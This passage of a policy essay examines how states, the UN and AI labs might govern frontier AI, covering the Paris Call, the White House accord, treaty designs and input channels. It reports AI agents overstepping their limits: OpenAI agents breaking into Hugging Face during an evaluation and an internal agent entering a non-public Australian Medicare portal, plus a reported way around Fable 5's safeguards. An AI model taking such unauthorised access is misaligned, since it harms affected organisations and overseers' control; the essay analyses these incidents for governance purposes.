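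These two positions are compatible, because the Geneva participants also discussed red lines and a safety group could accept any process that produced an enforceable ban. They would conflict if a wider process were slower, or if companies used their place in it to weaken the ban.

A third group of critics thinks multistakeholder processes give companies public power. In March 2021 more than 170 civil-society groups signed an open letter, organised by the Just Net Coalition, urging Guterres to drop his plan for a high-level multistakeholder body on digital cooperation. They expected large technology companies to dominate it. Harris Gleckman, a former UN official, argues in *Multistakeholder Governance and Democracy* (2018) that whoever convenes such a body chooses who counts as a stakeholder, and that citizens cannot vote the participants out. In his account, governments become one participant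 among several, although only they have a general duty to the public, and companies can gain a say in public policy without taking on that duty.

The best argument against excluding companies from UN meetings is that they have influence anyway. On 24 September, the day after he addressed the Council, Altman was one of several technology executives at a White House dinner with Trump and Xi Jinping, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Its report names no one from an NGO. If labs can speak privately to the leaders of the two main AI powers, keeping the labs out of a UN meeting mostly removes the part of their influence that others can see and answer.

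This reply works only if a public seat replaces some private lobbying. If companies gain a seat and keep their private access, the critics are right that the seat adds to companies' power. Research on access and influence has not settled which happens. A company would probably use both, so the critics' worry is strongest for a seat with a vote or veto, and weaker for a chance to speak on the record.

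Nighat Dad, who sat on the UN's earlier advisory body, thinks it matters less who attends. She told Stokel-Walker that only a few labs and their host states can slow AI down. She thinks the UN's job is to look after everyone else's interests.

### What developers and governments promised in Paris

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 is the main example so far of governments and labs signing the same text on frontier AI. French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 people, most of them by video. They included researchers, civil-society representatives and officials from the UN and the OECD, according to ABC Color's summary of the French presidency's communiqué.

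The Call contains some promises for developers, some for governments and some for both (full text in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

| Subject | Developers | Governments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Will disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | No separate promise |
| Outside testing | Will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Will help to build a common evaluation framework, as will developers |
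| Shutdown | Will have ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use | No separate promise |
| Liability | No separate promise | Recognise that the law needs to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders |
| Whistleblowers | Recognise the importance of reporting lines that protect their researchers | Will offer confidential channels and protection from retaliation |
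| Incidents | Will share information and recognise the value of stronger reporting | The same |

The shutdown promise is the most useful one the developers made, because it covers models that a lab hasn't released yet. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a promise limited to public products would not have covered that accident. The shutdown promise doesn't cover open-weight models that other people have already downloaded. The signatories acknowledge the related problem that people can strip the safeguards out of a model, but the developers promise nothing specific about it.

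The condition in the table weakens the promise on outside testing, and so does the requirement that evaluation be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A lab that now gives evaluators a week with a new model could continue to do so and say it had kept the promise.

Developers and governments also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. This commitment adds little where a standard is already compulsory, and nothing where a country has no standard. It could matter more where an authority has recognised a voluntary standard, because signatories would then have promised to follow it.

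On liability, governments promised only to recognise that the law needs to be clearer. RMF24 reported that, on the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister said an OpenAI agent had gained access in June to a portal with statistics from the public health system. The signatories had this sort of cross-border harm in mind, though they were thinking of larger incidents, but the governments' promise gave nobody harmed in this way a right to compensation.

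### Who signed, and who didn't

Published lists of the Paris Call's signatories differ. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies at launch. The countries were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Dutch ministry's list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and leaves out Sakana AI.

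The Dutch ministry says the three extra countries signed on the day rather than later. But the nine countries it lists are France and the eight whose leaders took part, so it may have counted participants as signatories. Public statements from the three governments don't settle whether they signed. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Finland's president confirmed his country's support for the declaration. The British government confirmed only that its prime minister had taken part, and Japan's prime minister stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models.

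Civil society's role in the Call is also unclear. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* says civil-society organisations signed, while Stanciuc describes LawZero, Bengio's AI safety organisation, as one of several research groups supporting the text. The Dutch list includes only governments and companies. The shared promises are addressed to policy makers, researchers and developers, so a human-rights group that signed would be endorsing other people's commitments, much as NGOs did when they endorsed the Global Digital Compact.

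The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion. Al Bayan also found no official EU representative among the participants, although the EU has the most detailed binding rules on AI. In the version published by the French presidency, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), the signatories praise a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". This is probably the declaration that Finland and Norway sponsored. Leaders from more than twenty countries backed that declaration in September, but France did not, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

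### The criticism from CeSIA

Stanciuc reports that CeSIA said the Paris Call had no means of enforcement. The text supports this criticism, as it contains no sanctions, no deadline for carrying out the promises and no level of risk at which developers must stop. A lab could disclose that its model is dangerous, publish the test results in the agreed format and still release the model. These omissions are serious for CeSIA, which had campaigned for enforceable red lines.

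In an interview published on the day of the meeting, Macron said France was creating the beginning of a regulation for frontier AI and would push for European rules that others could follow, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). The Call may turn out to be a first step towards law, as his remarks suggest, but it contains no promise to legislate on testing or shutdown, so it is hard to hold the other governments to his plan.

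The same interview covered a separate charter on children, which OpenAI and Anthropic were expected to join the next day. Macron said companies would accept the principle of an audit and certification before a model reached children. This is closer to licensing than anything in the Paris Call. Labs may find it easier to accept because it applies to one group of users and would not stop them from training a model or selling it to adults.

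### The White House accord

Arab News reports that Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. A week later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies. The Associated Press reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump planned to name someone to oversee it (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). NDTV Profit describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

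| | White House accord | Paris Call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governments | United States | Six at launch, or nine on the Dutch list |
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Ten at launch, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI |
| Civil society | No signatories reported | Some groups signed or gave support |
| Main promises | Internal controls, external auditor, board committee | Disclosure, independent evaluation, shutdown, incident reporting |
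| Penalties | None | None |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic are on both lists. Google and Meta signed with their own government but not in Paris, perhaps because they did not want to make commitments to foreign governments when Washington had declined to join. Mistral signed in Paris even though it opposed demands to slow down, which suggests it did not expect the Call to slow it down much.

The White House accord has narrower participation but a more powerful government behind it. All six companies are subject to US law, so the United States could make the accord's promises compulsory if Congress agreed. Most of the Paris governments have much less control over OpenAI and Anthropic. But Trump has said he does not want to rein in AI, and the accord gives foreign governments and NGOs no role in checking what the companies do.

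The external auditor might be the most useful part of the accord, but how useful depends on who chooses the auditor and who sees the results. A company that picks its own auditor and keeps the report private learns about its weaknesses, but the public learns very little.

### What a company's signature commits it to

Companies and governments that sign a declaration like the Paris Call make a political promise that is not legally binding. A company that signs does not become a party to a treaty or agree to international inspections, and other signatories cannot take it to an international court if it breaks the promise. Competitors that have not signed have no obligations under the declaration. Parliaments do not have to ratify their governments' signatures.

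The promise can still have consequences. Regulators might copy its wording into law, and customers could ask for the same terms in contracts. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers about their practices, so a company that falsely claims to have kept a promise could face legal trouble, though this seems doubtful for promises as loosely worded as those in Paris. Journalists and NGOs can also compare what a company does with what it signed, if they can find out what it does.

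Suppose a lab has signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord, and a model it is training gets around its restrictions and enters a hospital's computers. Under the Paris Call, the lab should have a way to shut the model down and should disclose the known risk. It has also agreed that sharing information about serious incidents is valuable, but it has no deadline for telling the hospital's government. Under the White House accord, the lab's auditor and board committee might learn of the intrusion. If the lab says nothing, the hospital will probably have to rely on its own country's law, if that law can be applied to the lab.

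## Can a body made up of states govern the companies that build frontier AI?

A body made up of states can only partly govern the companies that build frontier AI. It can review research, agree on technical standards and circulate warnings without permission from the states that host those companies. It can't make a company test a model, admit inspectors or stop a training run unless a host state gives the order. Other states can refuse to let a company sell to their citizens, which gives them some power over its products but much less over models it hasn't released.

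### Six functions

| Function | What states can do without the host states | What needs a host state | What needs the lab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific assessment | Appoint experts to review public research | Forcing a lab to hand over unpublished results | Sharing those results voluntarily |
| Technical standards | Agree on them and apply them at home | Making them compulsory where the lab works | Advice from engineers who know the newest systems |
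| Incident reporting | Share what governments and victims notice | A duty to report incidents that only the lab can see | Logs and a prompt, honest account |
| Testing | Test models that are on sale or free to download | Compulsory tests before release | Access to unreleased models |
| Inspection | Watch data centres from outside | A legal right of entry | Records, staff and access to the chips |
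| Limits on development | Restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment | A cap or ban on training | Data on what it is training |

Scientific assessment depends least on host states, and the UN already does it. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the Scientific Panel described the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as an unusually clear warning of how people could lose control of AI. But outside experts can judge such an incident only if a company discloses it.

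States also make progress on standards without a new treaty. Biometric Update reports that the ITU study group on security increased its work items on AI agents from eight to 25 in a year. These standards can specify, for example, what records an agent must leave. Governments still have to decide who must follow the standards and what happens to companies that don't.

Standards for the most capable models are harder to write from outside the labs. States might require extra scrutiny for any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing. If a lab then finds a method that needs only a tenth as much, its next model could fall below the threshold and still be as capable as models above it. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, point out that a lab or its government may not want to share such a discovery with an international body, because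 rivals could learn of it.

Any government can buy access to a model once it is on sale, but testing it before release usually depends on an invitation from the developer. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 before its launch, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A country whose institute is not invited has to rely on someone else's results, and governments have not settled whether they would accept each other's evaluations.

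*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) separates two inspection tasks: finding the chips, and checking that known chips are not being used for a large training run. States can try to find chips from outside by looking at electricity use and sales records. Checking how known chips are used is much harder without entering the building that houses them or trusting a monitoring device inside it.

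A few states without leading labs have unusual leverage over frontier AI development. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. But Taiwan isn't a UN member, so a UN body would lack one of the governments best placed to enforce a limit on development.

### Australia heard about a breach from the lab

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent got into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. It saw non-public statistics and file names but no individual patients' data, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. Documents tabled in parliament show who knew what afterwards, as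 Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports:

- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public.
- **11 September:** The agency's staff noticed the email.
- **15 September:** They confirmed the weakness and took the site offline.
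- **19 September:** The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute found out.

OpenAI therefore knew for at least 29 days before it told Australia. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*

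During those 29 days OpenAI could have warned Australia, which could do nothing about a breach it didn't know of. The United States, as OpenAI's main host state, could have required an earlier warning. An international rule that bound Australia but not the United States would not have changed OpenAI's duties in the United States.

Australia can still use its own law. ITPro notes that Australian law already prohibits computer intrusions, and a taskforce is considering whether OpenAI's agent broke the law. The government is also considering compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. A reporting rule would give Australia a claim against OpenAI if a warning came late, but Australia would still depend on the company to notice the incident and disclose it.

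The nine-day delay between the email and the call to the prime minister's office was a separate problem. OpenAI had sent the email to a poorly chosen address, and Australian officials were slow to tell each other about it. A body of states could fix much of this without involving any host state, by keeping a list of staffed contact points and forwarding each warning the same day. It would have many warnings to forward, since OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended.

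### A US order cut off users worldwide

On 12 June 2026, a week before the Medicare breach, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. A US official confirmed that the letter containing the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

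Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans, because it could not check users' nationality in real time. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. According to Biometric Update, the shutdown lasted 18 days. That figure fits Fable 5 best, because the government let selected US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again after two weeks.

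The US government knew more than anyone outside the company but shared little. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a "trusted partner", which CNN identified as Amazon, had told the government about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the demonstration it saw had found only minor, already known weaknesses. Customers could not judge whether the government or Anthropic was right.

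Only Washington could lift the order. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reports that the US government did so on 30 June, after Anthropic promised to address security risks and work with it on standards for future models. Arvutimaailm's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) reports that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the suspension had affected customers in Britain as well as the United States, and raised the issue of technological sovereignty. The British government had no vote on the order and no formal way to appeal it.

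This is good evidence that a host state can control a lab's products quickly and without a treaty. Anthropic disputed the government's reasons but complied. It is weaker evidence that a host state could stop development, because the order covered access to two finished models and left Anthropic free to train others. Ghaffary and Eastland report doubts about whether export controls can legally regulate access to a model.

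### An inspection agency

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman and two co-founders, proposes the best-known design. An authority modelled on the IAEA could inspect, audit and test any project above a certain level of capability or computing, and restrict its deployment. Tracking computing and energy use would help it find such projects.

Companies would first follow some of the future agency's rules voluntarily, and individual countries would then make the rules compulsory. Smaller models would stay outside the system, and each country would decide what an AI may say.

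OpenAI did not say who would vote in the agency or what would happen if a host state refused to admit inspectors. The IAEA's compulsory inspections exempt the leading nuclear powers. An AI agency that exempted the leading AI powers in the same way would not cover the United States and China, where it would have the most to inspect.

Regroup Playbook emphasises another weakness in the comparison, which is that software is much easier to copy than uranium. But training a frontier model still takes thousands of scarce, expensive chips, which inspectors could count. The nuclear approach is therefore more useful for controlling training than for controlling a model that has already leaked.

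### Certifying states, with trade as the penalty

Trager and colleagues would keep international inspectors out of the leading labs. Their International AI Organization would certify states, and would work as follows:

1. The organisation writes minimum standards with national regulators and companies.
2. Each state puts the standards into law. It might require licences for AI companies, for large data centres and for models trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations.
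3. The organisation checks whether the state has passed suitable laws and can enforce them.
4. Certified states refuse to import products that depend on AI from uncertified ones. They can also refuse to export advanced chips to them.
5. A state may have to enforce these trade limits to keep its own certificate.

Suppose a carmaker uses a model from a country that does not regulate its labs. The lab can keep training models, but the carmaker can't sell those cars in any certified country. The carmaker then has a reason to switch suppliers or lobby its government for better regulation.

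The fifth step addresses a common problem with sanctions, which is that each government would rather leave the burden to others. Under this step, a government that did nothing would lose its own certificate. But Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the system could break down if a large market left, and that software is harder to stop at a border than physical goods.

Under the plan, labs would help with standards but answer to their own governments. Small states could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. Two of the people who wrote the plan worked at Microsoft, which the system would regulate. The plan also assumes that countries with advanced AI have already begun to regulate it, so it is better at spreading those countries' rules to others than at persuading one of them to adopt rules in the first place.

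### An aviation-style standards body

Regroup Playbook suggests copying the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which writes common safety standards and leaves enforcement to national regulators. An AI version would handle safety and make national rules compatible, while countries argued about chip exports and access to computing in other forums.

Some demand for such a body already exists. Companies that audit AI models want an internationally recognised benchmark to audit against, and Amodei has called for a global standards body. If the new body copied ICAO's drafting panels, lab engineers would advise on the text and governments would adopt it.

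Letting states opt out of individual standards, as they can at ICAO, would make it easier for the United States to join an AI body, but the United States could then exempt its labs from the most important standard. When a state opts out of an aviation standard, other countries can refuse to let its aircraft land. It is harder for them to block an AI model that people can reach over the internet, and a country that blocks one loses a useful service.

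### Treaties to stop or slow development

The most restrictive detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that fears AI could cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to halt progress towards AI much smarter than people until developers can make it safe. That could take decades. The treaty sets two limits, measured by the total number of calculations in a training run:

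| Size of training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |

Training DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, so the treaty would prohibit another training run of that size. This is much stricter than the earlier proposal by Trager and colleagues, who suggested that developers should need a licence at 10²⁴ calculations.

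To enforce the limits, states would find existing chips, track new ones and keep any cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, in monitored buildings. An H100 working at half its top speed does about 5 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second. By a rough calculation, 16 of them would need about four years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴ calculations, but only two weeks to reach the monitored level. The limit on clusters would therefore slow a secret run above the prohibited level but do little to stop smaller unapproved runs.

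Labs might also get around the limits by finding more efficient training methods, so the treaty would ban some research too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how a technical body, staffed by people from some of the signatory states, could check such a ban, but leaves open which research states should prohibit. Scher and colleagues suggest interviews and whistleblower protections. The research ban is probably the hardest part of the treaty to check, because ideas, unlike chips, don't take up space or use electricity.

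Scher and colleagues propose a treaty governed by an executive council, with the United States and China as its first members. Other states could join the treaty, and perhaps later the council. Labs would have no seat on the council but would have to comply with the treaty. Scher and colleagues accept that inspections could leak secrets, that the United States would give up its lead and that the political will doesn't yet exist. They present the treaty as a goal to work towards in stages.

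Governments' proposals in 2026 were much less detailed. The declaration that Finland and Norway launched in September calls for compulsory testing before release and asks UN members to explore an institution that could convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Biometric Update reports that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, pointed to the ITU as an example for technical standards and to the IAEA for verification. Splitting the work this way would let states start on standards before they agreed on verification.

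| Design | Who would decide | Role of labs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection agency | Not specified | Volunteers at first, then regulated firms |
| Certification of states | A board with seats for states, technical experts and civil society | Advisers on standards; regulated at home |
| Aviation-style body | States | Advisers, if it copied ICAO; regulated at home |
| Treaty to halt development | The United States and China at first | Regulated firms |

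None of these designs makes a lab a party to a treaty. The closest is an option Trager and colleagues mention briefly, in which the certifying organisation would be a public-private partnership. They cite Gavi, the vaccine alliance, whose board includes companies and NGOs as well as governments.

### A rule adopted by 129 states

Suppose a treaty required labs to report serious incidents within three days. If 129 of the UN's 193 members, just enough for two thirds, adopted and ratified it, the number of developers it reached would still depend on which states those were.

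Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which the British government published. The list of signatories gives a rough idea of where frontier AI companies are based. Nine had their headquarters in the United States (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) and one, Zhipu, in China. The others were Cohere in Canada, Mistral in France, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates.

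| Who stays out | States bound | Listed companies whose home state is bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All six home states | 129 of 193 (67%) | 0 of 16 |
| Only the United States and China | 129 of 193 (67%) | 6 of 16 (38%) |

The 38 per cent figure overstates the treaty's reach, because the list counts every company equally and leaves out DeepSeek and Alibaba. The treaty's reach would be smaller if measured by computing power. The Scientific Panel estimates that the United States and China account for about 90 per cent of the computing power of the world's largest AI supercomputers, leaving about 10 per cent for all other countries.

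Companies are also subject to some laws outside the country where they are headquartered. Google DeepMind is based in London, so if Britain joined the body, the British government could impose duties on an important part of Google's AI work. Other governments could similarly regulate labs that have data centres in their countries. But a company could move some of this work if the rules became too burdensome, and the United States would still have authority over most of the largest developers.

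### Can the other states use their markets?

The best reply to this example is that labs want customers in the 129 states. The EU's AI Act shows how states could use access to their markets to regulate labs. It applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if the company has no office there. An American lab must normally appoint a representative in the EU. For the most capable models, it must also test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission.

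Under Articles 91 to 93, the European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion.

Some evidence suggests that this pressure works on foreign companies. In 2025, six of the nine American companies on the Seoul list signed the EU's voluntary code for complying with these duties, and xAI signed the code's safety chapter. Meta refused, but the Act applies to it anyway. If the EU's 27 members were among the 129 states and made the treaty's reporting rule a condition of sale, the rule could reach most of the American labs without the US government's consent.

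The Australian case shows the limits of the EU's power. The agent was an internal model, and the AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. That exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so lawyers could dispute whether it applies to an agent with internet access. The incident also might not have counted as serious, because the Act defines serious incidents by outcomes such as death, major disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property, and the agent had read statistics and file names.

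Even if OpenAI had been required to report to Brussels, Australia would not automatically have seen the report. An agreement among the 129 states could require each regulator to pass warnings to the country affected, define an incident more broadly, and cover models in testing. The pressure on companies would then come from one large market.

A lab can also leave a market. Meta said in July 2024 that it would withhold a new model from the EU because of uncertainty about the rules there. A large market can usually wait for a company to come back, but a small state such as Barbados might not get another offer. Smaller states would do better to adopt the same conditions as the EU than to bargain alone.

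Refusing a model also hurts the people who use it. The US order did so on a small scale, even though Anthropic's other models stayed available. If 129 states applied Trager and colleagues' import rule to an uncertified United States, they would have to reject a huge range of software and other products built with American AI, which makes the threat hard to believe. A narrower threat, such as fining a lab that hides an incident, would hurt the importing country much less.

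The host state may also retaliate, as the United States threatened to do over the charge on shipping emissions. Market access therefore gives a large group of states real influence over labs' commercial behaviour, but inspecting labs and limiting development still depend on the host states.

### Objections and replies

Labs release new models every few months, while ICAO takes about two years to write a standard. None of the designs above requires 193 states to approve each model, a process that would be far too slow. A treaty can set the duty to test and let a technical body update the tests. Scher and colleagues keep their council small partly so that it can change the rules quickly. Tony Oweke, the former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that states can also bring a resolution to the General Assembly at any time, without waiting for the next review of the Panel and the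 Dialogue.

A warning about an incident needs even less negotiation once governments have agreed where to send it. So slowness is a strong objection to a UN body that decides on individual models, but a weak one to a body that handles standards or warnings. Governments acting alone can be fast, but their decisions can still be hard to check, as the unexplained order to Anthropic showed.

Labs know far more about their systems than governments or the UN do, a gap Oweke also raised. States can narrow this gap by sharing staff. After an ICAO audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, for example, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States helped the country fix its safety problems. Trager and colleagues want the organisation they propose to offer similar help with AI.

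Even good staff can't assess a model they aren't allowed to see. Some labs have begun to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, but Regroup Playbook raises the question of who will check the evaluators. A body of states could set qualifications for them and require them to declare who pays them, without running any tests itself. Expertise is therefore more a problem of money and access than a reason to keep states out of governing these companies.

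An inspector who learns how a lab trains its models could pass that knowledge to a rival company or government. Trager and colleagues give this risk as the main reason to leave inspections to the host state. They also describe how the IAEA protects secret intelligence that governments give it by limiting access to a few staff, making them sign confidentiality agreements and punishing leaks. A similar system could help with AI, but they expect leading states to withhold some information anyway.

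The risk of exposing secrets depends on what inspectors need to see. A tester can find out whether a model gives instructions for a terrorist attack by asking it for them, without knowing how the lab trained it. A report that an agent has broken into a website need not reveal training methods either. Secrecy is a serious obstacle to international inspection of training, but it is a poor reason to hide safety test results or wait a month to report a breach.

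The United States and China did not sign the Finland–Norway declaration, and either could refuse to join a treaty. Trager and colleagues note that the permanent members of the Security Council shared an interest in stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Their interests differ more on AI, because each may see inspections as a chance to learn the others' secrets. Oweke described persuading Washington to trust the UN as "an extremely uphill task."

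Starting without the United States and China works reasonably well for standards and warnings, but not for limits on development. Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A halt by both countries without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. These are guesses, but they suggest that a group containing neither country would achieve very little by limiting development.

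A better reply is that governments can change their minds when their own interests change. The order to Anthropic showed that the Trump administration will restrict an American lab when it sees a security threat. It objects to letting others make that decision. Washington and Beijing may therefore accept a narrow agreement that leaves enforcement to each of them long before they accept foreign inspectors. Until they do, their refusal is a decisive objection to a UN body that inspects labs or limits training.

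The UN's new AI bodies are not allowed to discuss military AI, and national laws often leave it out too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found such exclusions across its sample. Governments often regulate military AI through unpublished rules, so outsiders can't tell whether a rule is secret or doesn't exist.

Trager and colleagues reply that private companies do most frontier development, so civilian rules would cover most of it. They also hope that governments could later adapt methods tested on civilian AI for military use. This is reasonable for testing and incident reporting. The EU AI Act's military exclusion applies only to systems sold exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so a lab can't escape the Act by also selling its system to an army.

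The exclusion weakens a limit on training much more. If states counted only the chips in civilian data centres, a government could move a prohibited project to a military one, and the other parties would have no right to inspect it. The limit would have to cover both kinds of data centre, so the United States and China would have to either let each other's inspectors into some of their most secret buildings or find a way to prove from outside what the chips were doing.

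## How could a UN body for frontier AI take input from labs and civil society?

A UN body for frontier AI could require labs to provide facts, have their engineers help with drafting, hear their lobbying in public and give outsiders a protected way to contradict them. Most UN meetings handle all of this through one channel, where an organisation registers, speaks for a few minutes and submits a paper. This makes it hard for diplomats to tell whether a lab's engineer is reporting a test result or arguing for an easier test. Separate channels would take more time and staff, but they would let states limit a lab's lobbying without losing information that only the lab has.

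### Four kinds of input

The table lists rules that states could adopt, even for a body that only wrote standards and passed on warnings. No UN body works this way now.

| | Facts only labs hold | Help with drafting | Advocacy | Outside scrutiny |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who supplies it | Labs | Engineers from labs, institutes and universities | Labs, trade associations, NGOs | Civil society, independent researchers, whistleblowers |
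| Right or duty | Duty, under host-state law | Neither; the body invites people | Right to submit | Right to submit and to protection |
| What the body publishes | Results, without dangerous or secret details | Drafts and requested changes | Everything, with funders | Findings, without the names of people at risk |
| Conflicts of interest | Independent checks on the lab's figures | Published interests; no lab employee sets a pass mark | Disclosure of funders and clients | Disclosure of funders; checks on claims |
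| Who decides | Independent experts judge the facts | Writers propose a text; states adopt it | States | Independent experts judge the claim; states act on it |

Labs should have to supply information that nobody else can collect, such as how often an unreleased model got around its restrictions. If disclosure is voluntary, labs can choose what to disclose, so the duty has to come from a host state's law. Where no such law exists, the body could still send every lab the same questions and publish a list of the labs that didn't answer.

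In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a paper for New York University's Center on International Cooperation, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) want technology companies to take part as "active stakeholders, not bystanders offering voluntary disclosure". But a company can take part without disclosing anything, so a duty to disclose would probably achieve more than participation.

The duty also needs to be specific. One civil-society submission to the Global Dialogue asked for compulsory disclosure of testing conditions and of failure rates by language and gender, according to CADE's *Civil society submission urges UN AI dialogue to prioritise Global Majority governance*. An overall failure rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a lab tests a model on 900 prompts in English, with nine failures, and 100 in Hausa, with 11. The lab can truthfully report a failure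 rate of 2 per cent, although the rate in Hausa was 11 times the rate in English.

When drafting, the body can choose whom to ask. Lab engineers know whether a proposed test is feasible, but so do some people at universities and national AI safety institutes. At a meeting in February 2026, diplomats, experts and company representatives discussed what makes scientific panels work. According to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), their answer included a small writing team with real authority, structured advice from many experts and clear rules for handling comments.

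A standards body could choose a few writers with no ties to labs and ask lab engineers to comment on their drafts. The engineers could then explain why a test gives false alarms, but they would not set the pass mark for their employers' next models. The body should publish each adviser's interests, which the rules for the Scientific Panel do not require.

Labs, trade associations and NGOs are all advocates when they argue for the rule they want, and the body should let each of them submit a paper. It shouldn't count papers as votes, since one company could pay ten associations to make the same argument. It should also start its public record before drafting begins, so that the record covers the agenda-setting that most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described.

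Outside scrutiny is the hardest input to obtain because the people who supply it often have little money or something to lose. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) gives the public, users and civil society the job of reporting risks and actual effects, and a part in public oversight. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) calls for civil society to assess proposed frameworks from the design phase, then monitor them and publish their failures. Neither task achieves much unless someone is required to read the reports and has access to the lab's records.

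The Geneva Dialogue did not admit people who represented only themselves, as a whistleblower from an AI lab would. National law may also fail to protect a whistleblower who goes to a UN body. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, protects certain lab employees who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people with the power to investigate inside the company, but it does not list UN bodies.

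A lab employee with evidence might do better to go to a national authority that could pass it on. If she wrote to the UN, a 1946 convention on its privileges would stop a national court from seizing her letter from UN files, but it would not stop the lab from dismissing her. The UN body would also have to check her claims, because an insider can be mistaken or hold a grudge.

### Seats, committees and votes

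| Design | Main advantage | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observer seats | Cheap, and easy for states to accept | Organisations that can afford to attend and lobby gain most |
| Advisory committee with fixed shares | No group can fill the room | Somebody must decide who belongs to which group |
| Technical working groups | Drafters learn early what is practical | Labs can supply more staff than NGOs or small states |
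| Company votes | Companies may feel more committed to the result | The firms under regulation help to choose the rules |
| Exclusion from some stages | Less pressure when states decide | States may adopt something unworkable, and lobbying moves to capitals |

If each group has a fixed share of seats, the balance between groups doesn't depend on who turns up. On 8 July 2026, the day after the Geneva Dialogue ended, several organisations held a separate meeting for 180 people. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) lists 70 of them as coming from civil society and 17 from industry. On the European committee that writes AI standards, industry outnumbered civil society. A committee of 20 with five places each for governments, companies, civil society and researchers would avoid both imbalances.

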